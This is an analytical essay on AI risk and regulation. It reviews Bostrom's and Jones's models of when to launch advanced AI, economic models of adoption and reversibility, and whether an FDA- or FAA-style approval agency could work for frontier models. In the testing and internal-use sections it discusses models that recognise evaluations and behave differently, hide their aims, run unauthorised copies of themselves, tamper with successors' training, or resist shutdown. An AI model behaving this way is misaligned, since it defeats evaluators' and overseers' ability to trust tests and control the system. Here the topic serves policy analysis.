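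Taleb and his coauthors argue that a small chance of ruin becomes a large one if people keep taking it. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years. They exempted local uses of nuclear power from the precautionary principle, because an accident there has limited reach and scientists have studied it thoroughly, but applied it to genetically modified crops, which they thought could spread and disrupt ecosystems everywhere. A 2016 National Academies review found no good evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. The review doesn't refute Taleb, because it examined the harm seen so far and his argument was about rare disasters. Still, farmers had been growing these crops widely for two decades, and most scientists regarded this use of the principle as a false alarm.

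### Is AI's worst case really different?

The scale argument depends on its third step, Alexander's claim that all other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways. This is too strong, since nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could also do damage without a clear limit. But the exaggeration weakens the argument only slightly, because governments already treat those technologies as exceptions, with secure laboratories for dangerous germs and tight controls on plutonium. The question is whether AI should be treated as an exception too.

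Tegmark argued that machines that surpassed people at every job could design their successors and build their own factories, which would make them more like a new species than a new tool. Ball replied that every general-purpose technology improves itself in some way. People used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and the process never ran out of control. Tegmark pointed out that people took part in each of those loops and set the pace. Without people in the loop, growth can be extremely fast, as in the chain reaction of an atomic bomb.

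Neither comparison settles the matter. Ball's examples all include human workers, so they can't show what would happen without humans. A bomb shows that fast growth is possible when each step triggers the next automatically, but AI research also needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments. 虎嗅网 describes a September 2026 paper on automated AI research that Hinton signed with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper warns that AI could speed up its own development, but says the evidence is preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data could slow the process. Wood's *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Hinton considers the risk of losing control significant but says experts are guessing at the odds.

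#### Every technology's opponents say theirs is the exception

Sceptics can reply that opponents of nuclear power also thought they had found a special danger. If regulators make an exception for everyone who is frightened enough, the scale argument leads to the over-caution it was meant to avoid. Alexander acknowledges this problem, and his first answer is that people may look at the details of a case. If Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, people could still act against it even though past fears of technology were exaggerated.

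That is true, but the example is easy because everyone agrees about bin Laden. A better test is to ask how the harm would happen and what would stop it. A reactor accident can be terrible, but the reactor can't copy itself, and the damage falls off with distance. Opponents of nuclear power could have known this at the time, so nuclear power was not an exception by this test. A highly contagious engineered virus would be an exception. So would an AI system that could copy itself, hide its aims and resist being shut down, if anyone built one. Most current AI products, such as the scan readers that the FDA clears, would not be exceptions.

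Some of the warnings come from people who build frontier models, and these deserve some weight because the builders know the systems well and would lose money if governments slowed them down. But engineers may also enjoy believing that their work is the most important in the world, and claiming that a product is dangerously powerful can attract investors. The warnings are a reason to investigate, though they can't replace evidence about how the harm would occur.

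### Does the danger justify more state power?

Someone can accept that AI might do unbounded harm and still oppose strict rules, because governments can do lasting harm too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Kokotajlo, argued that rules strict enough to satisfy people who think disaster is almost certain might cause a disaster themselves, by leading to a worldwide dictatorship or by putting governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would have done it better.

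If a strict licensing system halved the chance of an AI catastrophe but added six percentage points to the chance of permanent dictatorship, whether to adopt it would depend on how high the chance of catastrophe was to begin with.

| Chance of AI catastrophe without the system | Chance of either disaster with it |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 46% |
| 10% | About 11% |

With these invented numbers, a person who starts at 80% should want the system, and one who starts at 10% should narrowly oppose it. People who all take the danger seriously can therefore disagree about the same law.

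Proposals also differ in how much power they would grant. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was that companies publish what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project, and explain why they expect those systems to behave. This would give the state little new power and make it harder for anyone to concentrate power in secret. His most extensive proposal was a single United Nations project in which countries would vote on each major training run. Kokotajlo also worried that large companies would shape any system of required tests to suit themselves, and said this was part of why he left OpenAI.

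Ball's later position is perhaps the best evidence that the scale argument can persuade people who doubt its most alarming premise. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Ball opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, and remains sceptical that AI will try to kill everyone. But he wants the state to help manage the risk that criminals or terrorists use AI for catastrophic attacks on, for example, hospitals and power plants. A developer worth $800 billion could not cover $5 trillion of damage from such an attack, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak a deterrent. He also thinks that security agencies will take an interest in powerful AI regardless of what anyone else wants, and may try to monopolise it unless the law limits their role in advance. He would put private institutions between the government and the AI companies.

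Even $5 trillion of damage is bounded harm, because society would eventually recover. It justifies rules that go beyond lawsuits, but not necessarily a veto over every frontier model. Some controls can also be placed outside the model. In the debate, Ball favoured requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check whether a customer is trying to build a dangerous virus. Such checks can stop a terrorist who has had help from a chatbot. They would do much less against a system that had escaped human control, because it could look for another way to cause harm. The risk of such an escape is the best argument for a veto.

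*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, tries to write the principle of scale into law. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards for each level. The proposal borrows this idea from the categories the United States already uses for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Officials can rank a germ by how easily it spreads and how often it kills, but they have no equally reliable way to measure how likely a model is to escape control. Ranking a model too low would exempt it from the strict rules, and ranking too many models too high would repeat the mistakes Aaronson and Tabarrok warn about.

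## When is delaying a powerful technology worth what it costs?

Delaying a useful drug causes deaths, and delaying advanced AI could cause far more if AI would have cured the diseases that kill most people. Several philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to work out how long a delay is justified, and their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about whose lives count and whether society could undo the harm once it saw it.

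### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and illness, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could find cures for both. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people will still die if they don't build superintelligence, whereas someone who doesn't play roulette is safe.

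Bostrom, a philosopher, is best known for warning about human extinction, and his earlier work gave great weight to future generations. Here he counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

1. The average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.
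3. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, average remaining life after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

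The arithmetic is correct, but an average is a poor way to judge a bet like this. At a risk just under 97%, anyone who accepted the bet would very probably die at once, and the average stays high only because of a small chance of living for many centuries. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The calculation also compares only launching AI now with never launching it, while most people who want to slow AI down would like to launch it later and more safely.

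### How long should the patient wait?

A patient might postpone an operation until surgeons become better at it, but could die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model applies the same reasoning to AI. Safety research gradually reduces the risk of a launch, while people go on dying of other causes. Another year's wait is worthwhile if:

fall in the risk from AI during the year > yearly death rate × chance that the launch succeeds

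If the risk *p* falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the death rate is *m*, waiting is worthwhile while *rp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*). The right-hand side is the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The best time to launch is therefore when *p* has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *r*). Bostrom's full formula also allows for the few deaths that would still happen after a successful launch, but this makes little difference.

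Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety research halves that risk every five years. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, or one divided by the 40 years that the average person has left. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2.6 percentage points, but people who die that year lose their 80% chance of surviving the launch, an average loss of 2 points (2.5% of 80%). By the third year, the gain is slightly smaller than the loss, so it is best to launch after about two years, when the risk is still 15%.

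Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives would calculate differently. Individual deaths would no longer count against waiting, but other threats to the whole species would, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If those threats add up to a 0.1% risk a year, and a successful launch would end them, the best wait is about 24 years.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
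|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 years | 15% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| 5 years | 10% | 79.3% | 89.6% |
| 10 years | 5% | 73.8% | 94.1% |
| 24 years | 0.7% | 54.1% | 96.9% |
| 40 years | 0.1% | 36.3% | 96.0% |

The third column hardly changes over the first five years. Waiting five years instead of two would lower a living person's chance of benefiting by 1.4 points but raise humanity's chance of survival by almost 5 points. A person who gave humanity's survival even a third as much weight as their own would prefer to wait five years.

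The death rate of 2.5% is also too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is only 0.8% of the world's population, because most people now alive will not die for decades. At 0.8%, the same rule gives a best wait of about nine years, or slightly less if aging is taken into account. The two-year answer depends on the simplified death rate as well as on Bostrom's moral assumption.

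A low starting risk favours an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers, and safety research halves it every five years, launching at once would be best for people now alive, but waiting about 14 years would be best for humanity's survival.

#### What changes the best date

Bostrom adds that discounting future years usually favours waiting, because the centuries a person might gain lose much of their value while the danger of dying soon keeps most of its weight. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person wants it sooner, and discounting can have the opposite effect. He also notes that a person may value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth, which again favours caution.

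The table shows Bostrom's results when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years of life gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

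The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. Waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast.

Medical progress could also make a longer delay worthwhile. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that other research would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most people alive today could then expect to live long enough to benefit. His argument for an early launch therefore depends partly on the assumption that nothing else will cure ageing soon. He treats success by other routes as a variation on his main model and does not estimate how likely it is.

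### A short pause at the end

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could study the system and use it to help them. He assumes a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, before the easy problems run out.

In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some versions, it is better to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

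He also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is. Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, the developer should launch early if the system passes its safety tests and wait if it fails. But the tests in this model are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. They can catch an extremely dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one.

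The case for a late pause is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from a drawing of it. But it assumes, without data, that progress would speed up when the system arrived. If it did not, there would be less reason to hurry towards the system. An advanced system would also be dangerous to study if it could escape or deceive the people testing it.

Someone would have to enforce the pause. Bostrom compares three possibilities:

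- **A company that is ahead of its rivals** could use its lead to do more safety work. This needs no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up, but current leads last only a few months.
- **A government** could impose a longer pause, though it might exempt military projects or find the ban hard to lift.
- **An international agreement** could stop developers from moving to another country, but would need strict enforcement everywhere, which might itself lead towards a worldwide dictatorship.

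A badly timed pause could also leave the world in more danger. If governments acted too early, people might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen plausible ways for a pause to go wrong but doesn't estimate their likelihood. He thinks allowing a system to launch only after it met safety standards might in theory be better than a complete ban, although officials would struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

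### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, and if it goes wrong, nobody else dies. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for ignoring how this differs from launching a superintelligence. He points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a permanent ban.

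A majority that votes to wait also imposes a risk, as Bostrom's supporters could point out, because some sick people who would have taken the gamble will die waiting. But doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient, even when surgery would lengthen the patient's life, so Bostrom's surgery analogy supports Häggström on consent.

People's interests also differ too much for one patient to represent everyone. Suppose a successful launch added 20 years to each person's life. Someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. He concludes that the best launch date is earlier if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend.

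This assumes that the worst off would receive the new treatments. Bostrom leaves aside which countries and individuals would benefit most. An early launch would help poor people much less if they had to wait decades for the treatments, and they could end up worse off than they are now if a few people controlled superintelligence.

#### Future generations and other preferences

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. The simplest calculation therefore treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% very long lives. Most people would find the second launch appalling, yet it is better in one respect, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. If it is unacceptable even with that advantage, a gain in average life expectancy can't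 be enough to justify the first.

Häggström objects to leaving out future generations because many people now alive care about what happens after they die, so a calculation that counts only their own years and comfort misses part of what they want. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since the young care about their grandparents and the old about their grandchildren. But this argument covers only relatives who have already been born.

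Häggström suspects that ordinary people would think it mad to ask how large a risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to show this. People's behaviour is also mixed evidence, since governments spend far more on today's citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. But people can care less about the distant future and still mind whether there is one.

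Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers will remember the comparison between rushing and life-saving surgery, while Bostrom can say that he only explored one moral view. The accusation is partly unfair. The paper's title mentions existing people, and Bostrom says in the conclusion that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, he also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and admits that a planned analysis of extinction risk might never get done. But in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count, so a politician could easily quote that sentence without the restriction.

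### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. Another year of AI is then worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a person's annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). For an average American, a year of life is currently worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000, so the ratio is about six, below that threshold.

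As people become richer, they have more to lose by dying, so at some point they should switch the AI off. The timing depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, which was the assumption behind the Kelly betting rule, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. A more cautious assumption, common in economics, is that there is a limit to how much satisfaction consumption can bring. In that case, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

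If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio would be five, which is less than six, so using AI at all would be a mistake under either assumption.

Jones then considers a single extinction risk at launch and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. A higher number in the first column means that extra consumption loses value faster.

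| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

For cautious people, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk from AI, but longer life justifies a large one. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra televisions do, and dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI. Jones's and Bostrom's highest limits on acceptable risk therefore both depend on the medical benefits. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not much healthier should accept very little risk.

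Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can make a gamble on AI more attractive. If AI halves the death rate, the largest acceptable risk of extinction can exceed 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. But this assumes that nobody would ever halve the death rate without AI. If medicine would do so anyway in a century or two, AI would bring the benefit forward by only that much, while extinction would be permanent, so the comparison would favour caution.

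Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though people may consider the former worse. He also acknowledges that it leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden added that possibility in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had affected his results on pauses and that, with the error corrected, a pause was best in some cases.

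#### Spending money instead of time

Society could also try to make the risk fall faster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically spend to save one life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head in the United States. He calculates that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk would usually be worthwhile, even if we gave no weight to future generations. In his main example, the best share to spend is about 16%.

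That example assumes spending can remove at most half of the risk and that a full year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. Nobody knows whether either figure is right, and money would achieve little if there were too few good researchers to hire. If both the risk and the effect of spending are small enough, the best amount to spend is zero.

Faster research would make waiting more useful. In the earlier example, suppose extra money halved the risk every two years instead of every five. People now alive would do best to wait about three years instead of two, but the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 15%.

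### Can society change its mind?

Bostrom and Jones mostly study a single launch that either succeeds or kills everyone. Other economists have studied a technology that spreads gradually through the economy, so people can learn about its dangers as they go.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models industries that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might not be able to remove chatbots after learning that they harm education. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

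An industry should switch when the immediate gain from the new technology is greater than:

chance that a disaster happens soon × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In the model, caution is warranted only because an industry may be unable to switch back. If every industry always could, the second term would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

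Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and there is a 50% chance that each industry gets stuck with the technology. The damage ranges from one to five times what an industry produces. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the technology if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

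Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so a more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. That assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks and disinformation, but it would be wrong for an AI whose extra ability went mainly into preventing accidents. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if society found ways to prevent misuse.

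Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use more heavily in dangerous industries. If officials didn't know enough to set a separate tax for each industry, they could allow the technology in the safest ones and ban it from the rest until more time had passed without a disaster.

#### Learning by use

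In this model, people learn about the danger by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), they learn by using it, which can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose there are two periods. Using AI in either one brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, in which case using it also does damage of 4. Full use in the first period shows whether AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

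| Expected value of adopting AI fully now | If adoption can be reversed | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| First period: 1 − 0.35 × 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Second period, if AI is harmless: 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| Second period, if AI is harmful | 0 | −0.95 |
| Total | +0.19 | −0.76 |

Society should expect a loss from adopting AI in the first period. That loss is worth accepting to find out whether AI is safe, but only if society can stop afterwards; otherwise, it shouldn't start. At a lower risk of harm, such as 20%, it should adopt AI fully if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, it should limit AI to about two-thirds of its possible uses in the first period, so that a bad result does less damage.

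Gans points out that laboratory tests miss some effects on behaviour. A chatbot might discourage students from working by making cheating easy, or it might help them over several years through personal lessons, and a short test would not show which. Regulators might learn very little about harms like these by waiting while nobody uses the technology.

But learning by use works only if the harm appears soon and people act on it. The cancers caused by diethylstilbestrol took many years to appear, and Merck was slow to withdraw Vioxx. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people could notice and respond to. Using an AI that hid its real aims, however, would produce reassuring evidence until it was too late. Häggström thinks a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with human interests might well hide both those aims and its intelligence.

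Slow adoption would not help much against an AI that escaped human control. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry that hasn't adopted the technology avoids the damage, but such an AI could harm people everywhere, including those who had never used it. A government would therefore have to stop the first dangerous system instead of limiting how many industries used it.

#### Which AI releases can be reversed?

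AI companies can undo some releases but not others. A company that provides a model over the internet can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable, although it can't undo harm that users have already caused. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can keep copies and nobody can recall them all. A model that copied itself and resisted shutdown would be even harder to remove. So Gans's argument for early use fits an ordinary chatbot on a company's own servers fairly well, while Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting is a better fit for publishing a powerful model's weights, even if the two models have the same abilities.

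Knowledge of how to build a technology is especially hard to take back, so Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, treat all development as irreversible. They also drop the assumption that the government learns as much as companies do. A company that sees no disaster may become slightly more confident each month, enough to keep going but not enough to satisfy a regulator who had seen the same evidence. A tax might not stop the company, and in the worst case the public's losses could be unlimited.

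Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the safest rule is to let companies develop the technology freely up to a limit and no further, with the regulator raising the limit as its own evidence of safety improves. They designed this rule to protect against the worst case, so it may hold back a technology that later proves harmless. It also depends on measuring development in a way that tracks the danger. The EU already uses the amount of computation to decide which models need extra safety measures, but developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount. A limit on computation would therefore become less strict every year unless the regulator lowered it.

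## Could an approval agency for AI work as the FDA does?

A regulator can't enforce a limit on AI development unless it knows what companies are building and how dangerous it is. The FDA can find out both about a heart valve. Whether an agency could do the same for a frontier model is a separate question from whether it should have a veto. Someone could think AI companies should need permission and still conclude that, for now, nobody could run an approval system well.

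Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicine. They ask what makes it workable, and identify six conditions that regulators of drugs and devices depend on. The last column applies these conditions to AI as it stood in December 2026:

| Condition | A high-risk device, such as the Trilogy valve | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The maker must build it almost exactly as the FDA approved it | Weak, because developers and users can change a model after release |
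| Identifiable firms | One company applies and answers for the device | Good for the leading developers, weak for firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure known risks | Doctors know which complications to look for and can count them | Fair for cyberattacks, weak for loss of control |
| Visible testing | Hospitals run the trials under FDA rules | Partial, and only where companies let outsiders in |
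| Visible development | Surgeons, hospitals and insurers would notice a secret product | Partial, because large training runs need large data centres |
| A supporting industry structure | A manageable number of makers, plus doctors and insurers who can refuse a bad product | Few leading developers, but no profession like medicine |

Regulation helped create several of these conditions. Drug trials are easy to see partly because companies must register their drugs with the FDA before testing them on people. Carpenter and Ezell therefore don't treat the gaps in AI as proof that approval is impossible.

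### A product that changes after approval

One patient's experience with a Trilogy valve is good evidence about the next patient's valve, because the two are practically identical. AI models vary much more. A developer can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), and a customer can connect it to software that lets it run programs or browse the web. Either change can make the model more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an accident involving one version is evidence about the others.

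The FDA can already approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, so that the maker doesn't have to apply again for each update. This suits software that reads medical scans, because its maker can list the likely changes. It would be harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know what new abilities an update will bring.

Models with published weights are even harder to regulate this way. Anyone with suitable hardware can alter a copy and remove its safeguards, so a regulator that approved the original would know little about the copies in use. Carpenter and Ezell add that the people who adapt a model often lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as thoroughly as its developer could. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published capable models, and an American agency couldn't stop people abroad from copying those.

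### Can a regulator find the developers?

For now, a regulator could easily list the leading developers. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and Carpenter and Ezell think this could keep the industry small enough to supervise. But better algorithms could let many smaller groups build dangerous models cheaply.

Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they use enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Data centre owners could report them. But a developer might move to a country with weaker rules, and a dangerous model could do harm far beyond that country. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter more for AI than for medicine. They don't assume that countries would compete to have the weakest rules. Europe used to regulate drugs more loosely than the United States, but it moved towards the stricter system.

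The FDA also has help that an AI agency would lack. Someone who secretly makes a new drug will struggle to sell much of it, because insurers won't pay for it and most doctors won't prescribe it. A business, however, can buy access to an AI model without consulting any comparable expert.

### Tests that miss the danger

Drug reviewers know to check the liver because it breaks down many drugs, and researchers have studied the resulting damage for decades. Common side effects also appear often enough in a trial for statisticians to estimate their frequency. Reviewers would have no comparable knowledge about AI catastrophes, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval.

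Some AI dangers are easy to name, but it is hard to estimate how likely they are, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, mostly finds problems the testers have thought of. American regulators had the same trouble with finance. Their stress tests of the large mortgage companies before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

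Even a well-chosen test can't rule out rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. It could still fail 300,000 times in a billion similar tasks. That would be tolerable for most products, since people could fix each fault as it appeared, but not when a single failure might be irreversible.

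The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Unlike a heart valve, an AI model may recognise the test and behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

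Testers can look for signs of this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Reading it helps only if the reasoning that matters appears there, and Apollo plans to investigate at OpenAI whether it does.

Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests, and researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testing AI in ordinary use would help in the same way, but only if a dangerous model could do little damage before anyone noticed.

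Measuring what a model can do is sometimes difficult too. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The score depended heavily on how METR decided to treat some of the results. If an agency used such a score to refuse a release, the company would probably challenge the refusal.

### Danger before release

An AI model can be dangerous as soon as a company has trained it, because a thief could copy it or the company could start using it internally, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval, cites a finding by the think tank RAND that even heavy spending on security might not stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model's weights.

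Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also warns about internal use, where a model with the wrong aims might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. Evaluators who see only the finished model, shortly before release, would arrive too late. As an example, Apollo cites a recent incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and began much earlier in development.

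Outsiders have begun to examine how AI companies use their models internally. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. All four took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined. An FDA-style review at the point of sale would leave a large gap because it would not cover internal use. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether companies should also need approval for large training runs.

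### Approval at several stages

*Certified Safe* proposes exactly that. Its model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft designs, more than the FDA. A new agency would supervise any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations:

1. **Planning.** The company reports how much computation it intends to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and need nothing more.
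2. **Before training.** The company applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, sets a timetable, predicts what the model will be able to do at each checkpoint, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application.
3. **During training.** The company tests the model at the checkpoints. The agency lists what the company must prove before release, and the company plans a test for each item.
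4. **Before release.** The company runs the tests and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency issues a certificate that sets conditions on its use.
5. **After release.** The company maintains the required safety and security measures, and the agency can order a recall.

Companies have a reason to make honest predictions in the second stage. A company that overstates its model's future abilities has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that understates them risks having to pause training. The agency would also learn whether developers can predict their models' abilities. If they often can't, that is a good reason to proceed more slowly.

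This design protects well against theft and makes development much more visible. It does less to address secret internal use, which *Certified Safe* lists among its main unsolved problems. The third stage is also vulnerable, because the agency needs a list of requirements that together would ensure safety, and nobody yet knows how to write one for loss of control.

*Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of these aircraft crashed abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would be at least as tempted to rely on developers' staff, because they understand the models best.

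### Approving uses instead of models

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA-style review fits finished applications much better than general models, though it doesn't take a side on whether the United States needs a new agency. A regulator can check whether a hiring program or a scan reader does what its maker claims, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general model. For general models, the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulators, who look for risks to the whole system. It would also require developers to document their models and training data, so that other companies could properly test the applications they build.

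The institute also wants developers to show that their products work, as drug companies must. Most AI rules deal only with harm, and a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits without evidence of both. Such a requirement would have been useful for the Epic sepsis program, which many hospitals used although it missed most cases. But reviewing the applications built on a model would not stop the model from escaping human control before any had been built.

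AI Now's most encouraging lesson is that regulation can produce knowledge. Companies learned much of what they know about how drugs work because the FDA wouldn't let them sell a drug without evidence. If developers needed similar evidence to release a model, they would have a strong reason to invent better tests. An approval process depends on good tests, but it could also lead developers to create them.

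Carpenter and Ezell also point out that federal drug law developed in stages. The 1906 law let the government act against most drugs only after they were on sale. As the science of testing improved, Congress began requiring review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with registration and reporting.

Medicine had more than 50 years to go through this process, though, and each accident in that time did limited harm. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might be irreversible, which could justify stricter rules from the start. A government that takes this seriously may have to require proof of safety before good tests exist, and accept that it will reject some safe models.

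### The case against licensing

In 2023, soon after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed the idea in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They made four main objections:

- **Expertise.** People use AI in every industry, and judging its use in policing takes different knowledge from judging its use in music. An agency responsible for all of it would be regulating the whole economy.
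- **Capture.** Large companies that helped to design the rules could make them too expensive for smaller rivals.
- **Speed.** Developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so an audit might be out of date before an official signed it.
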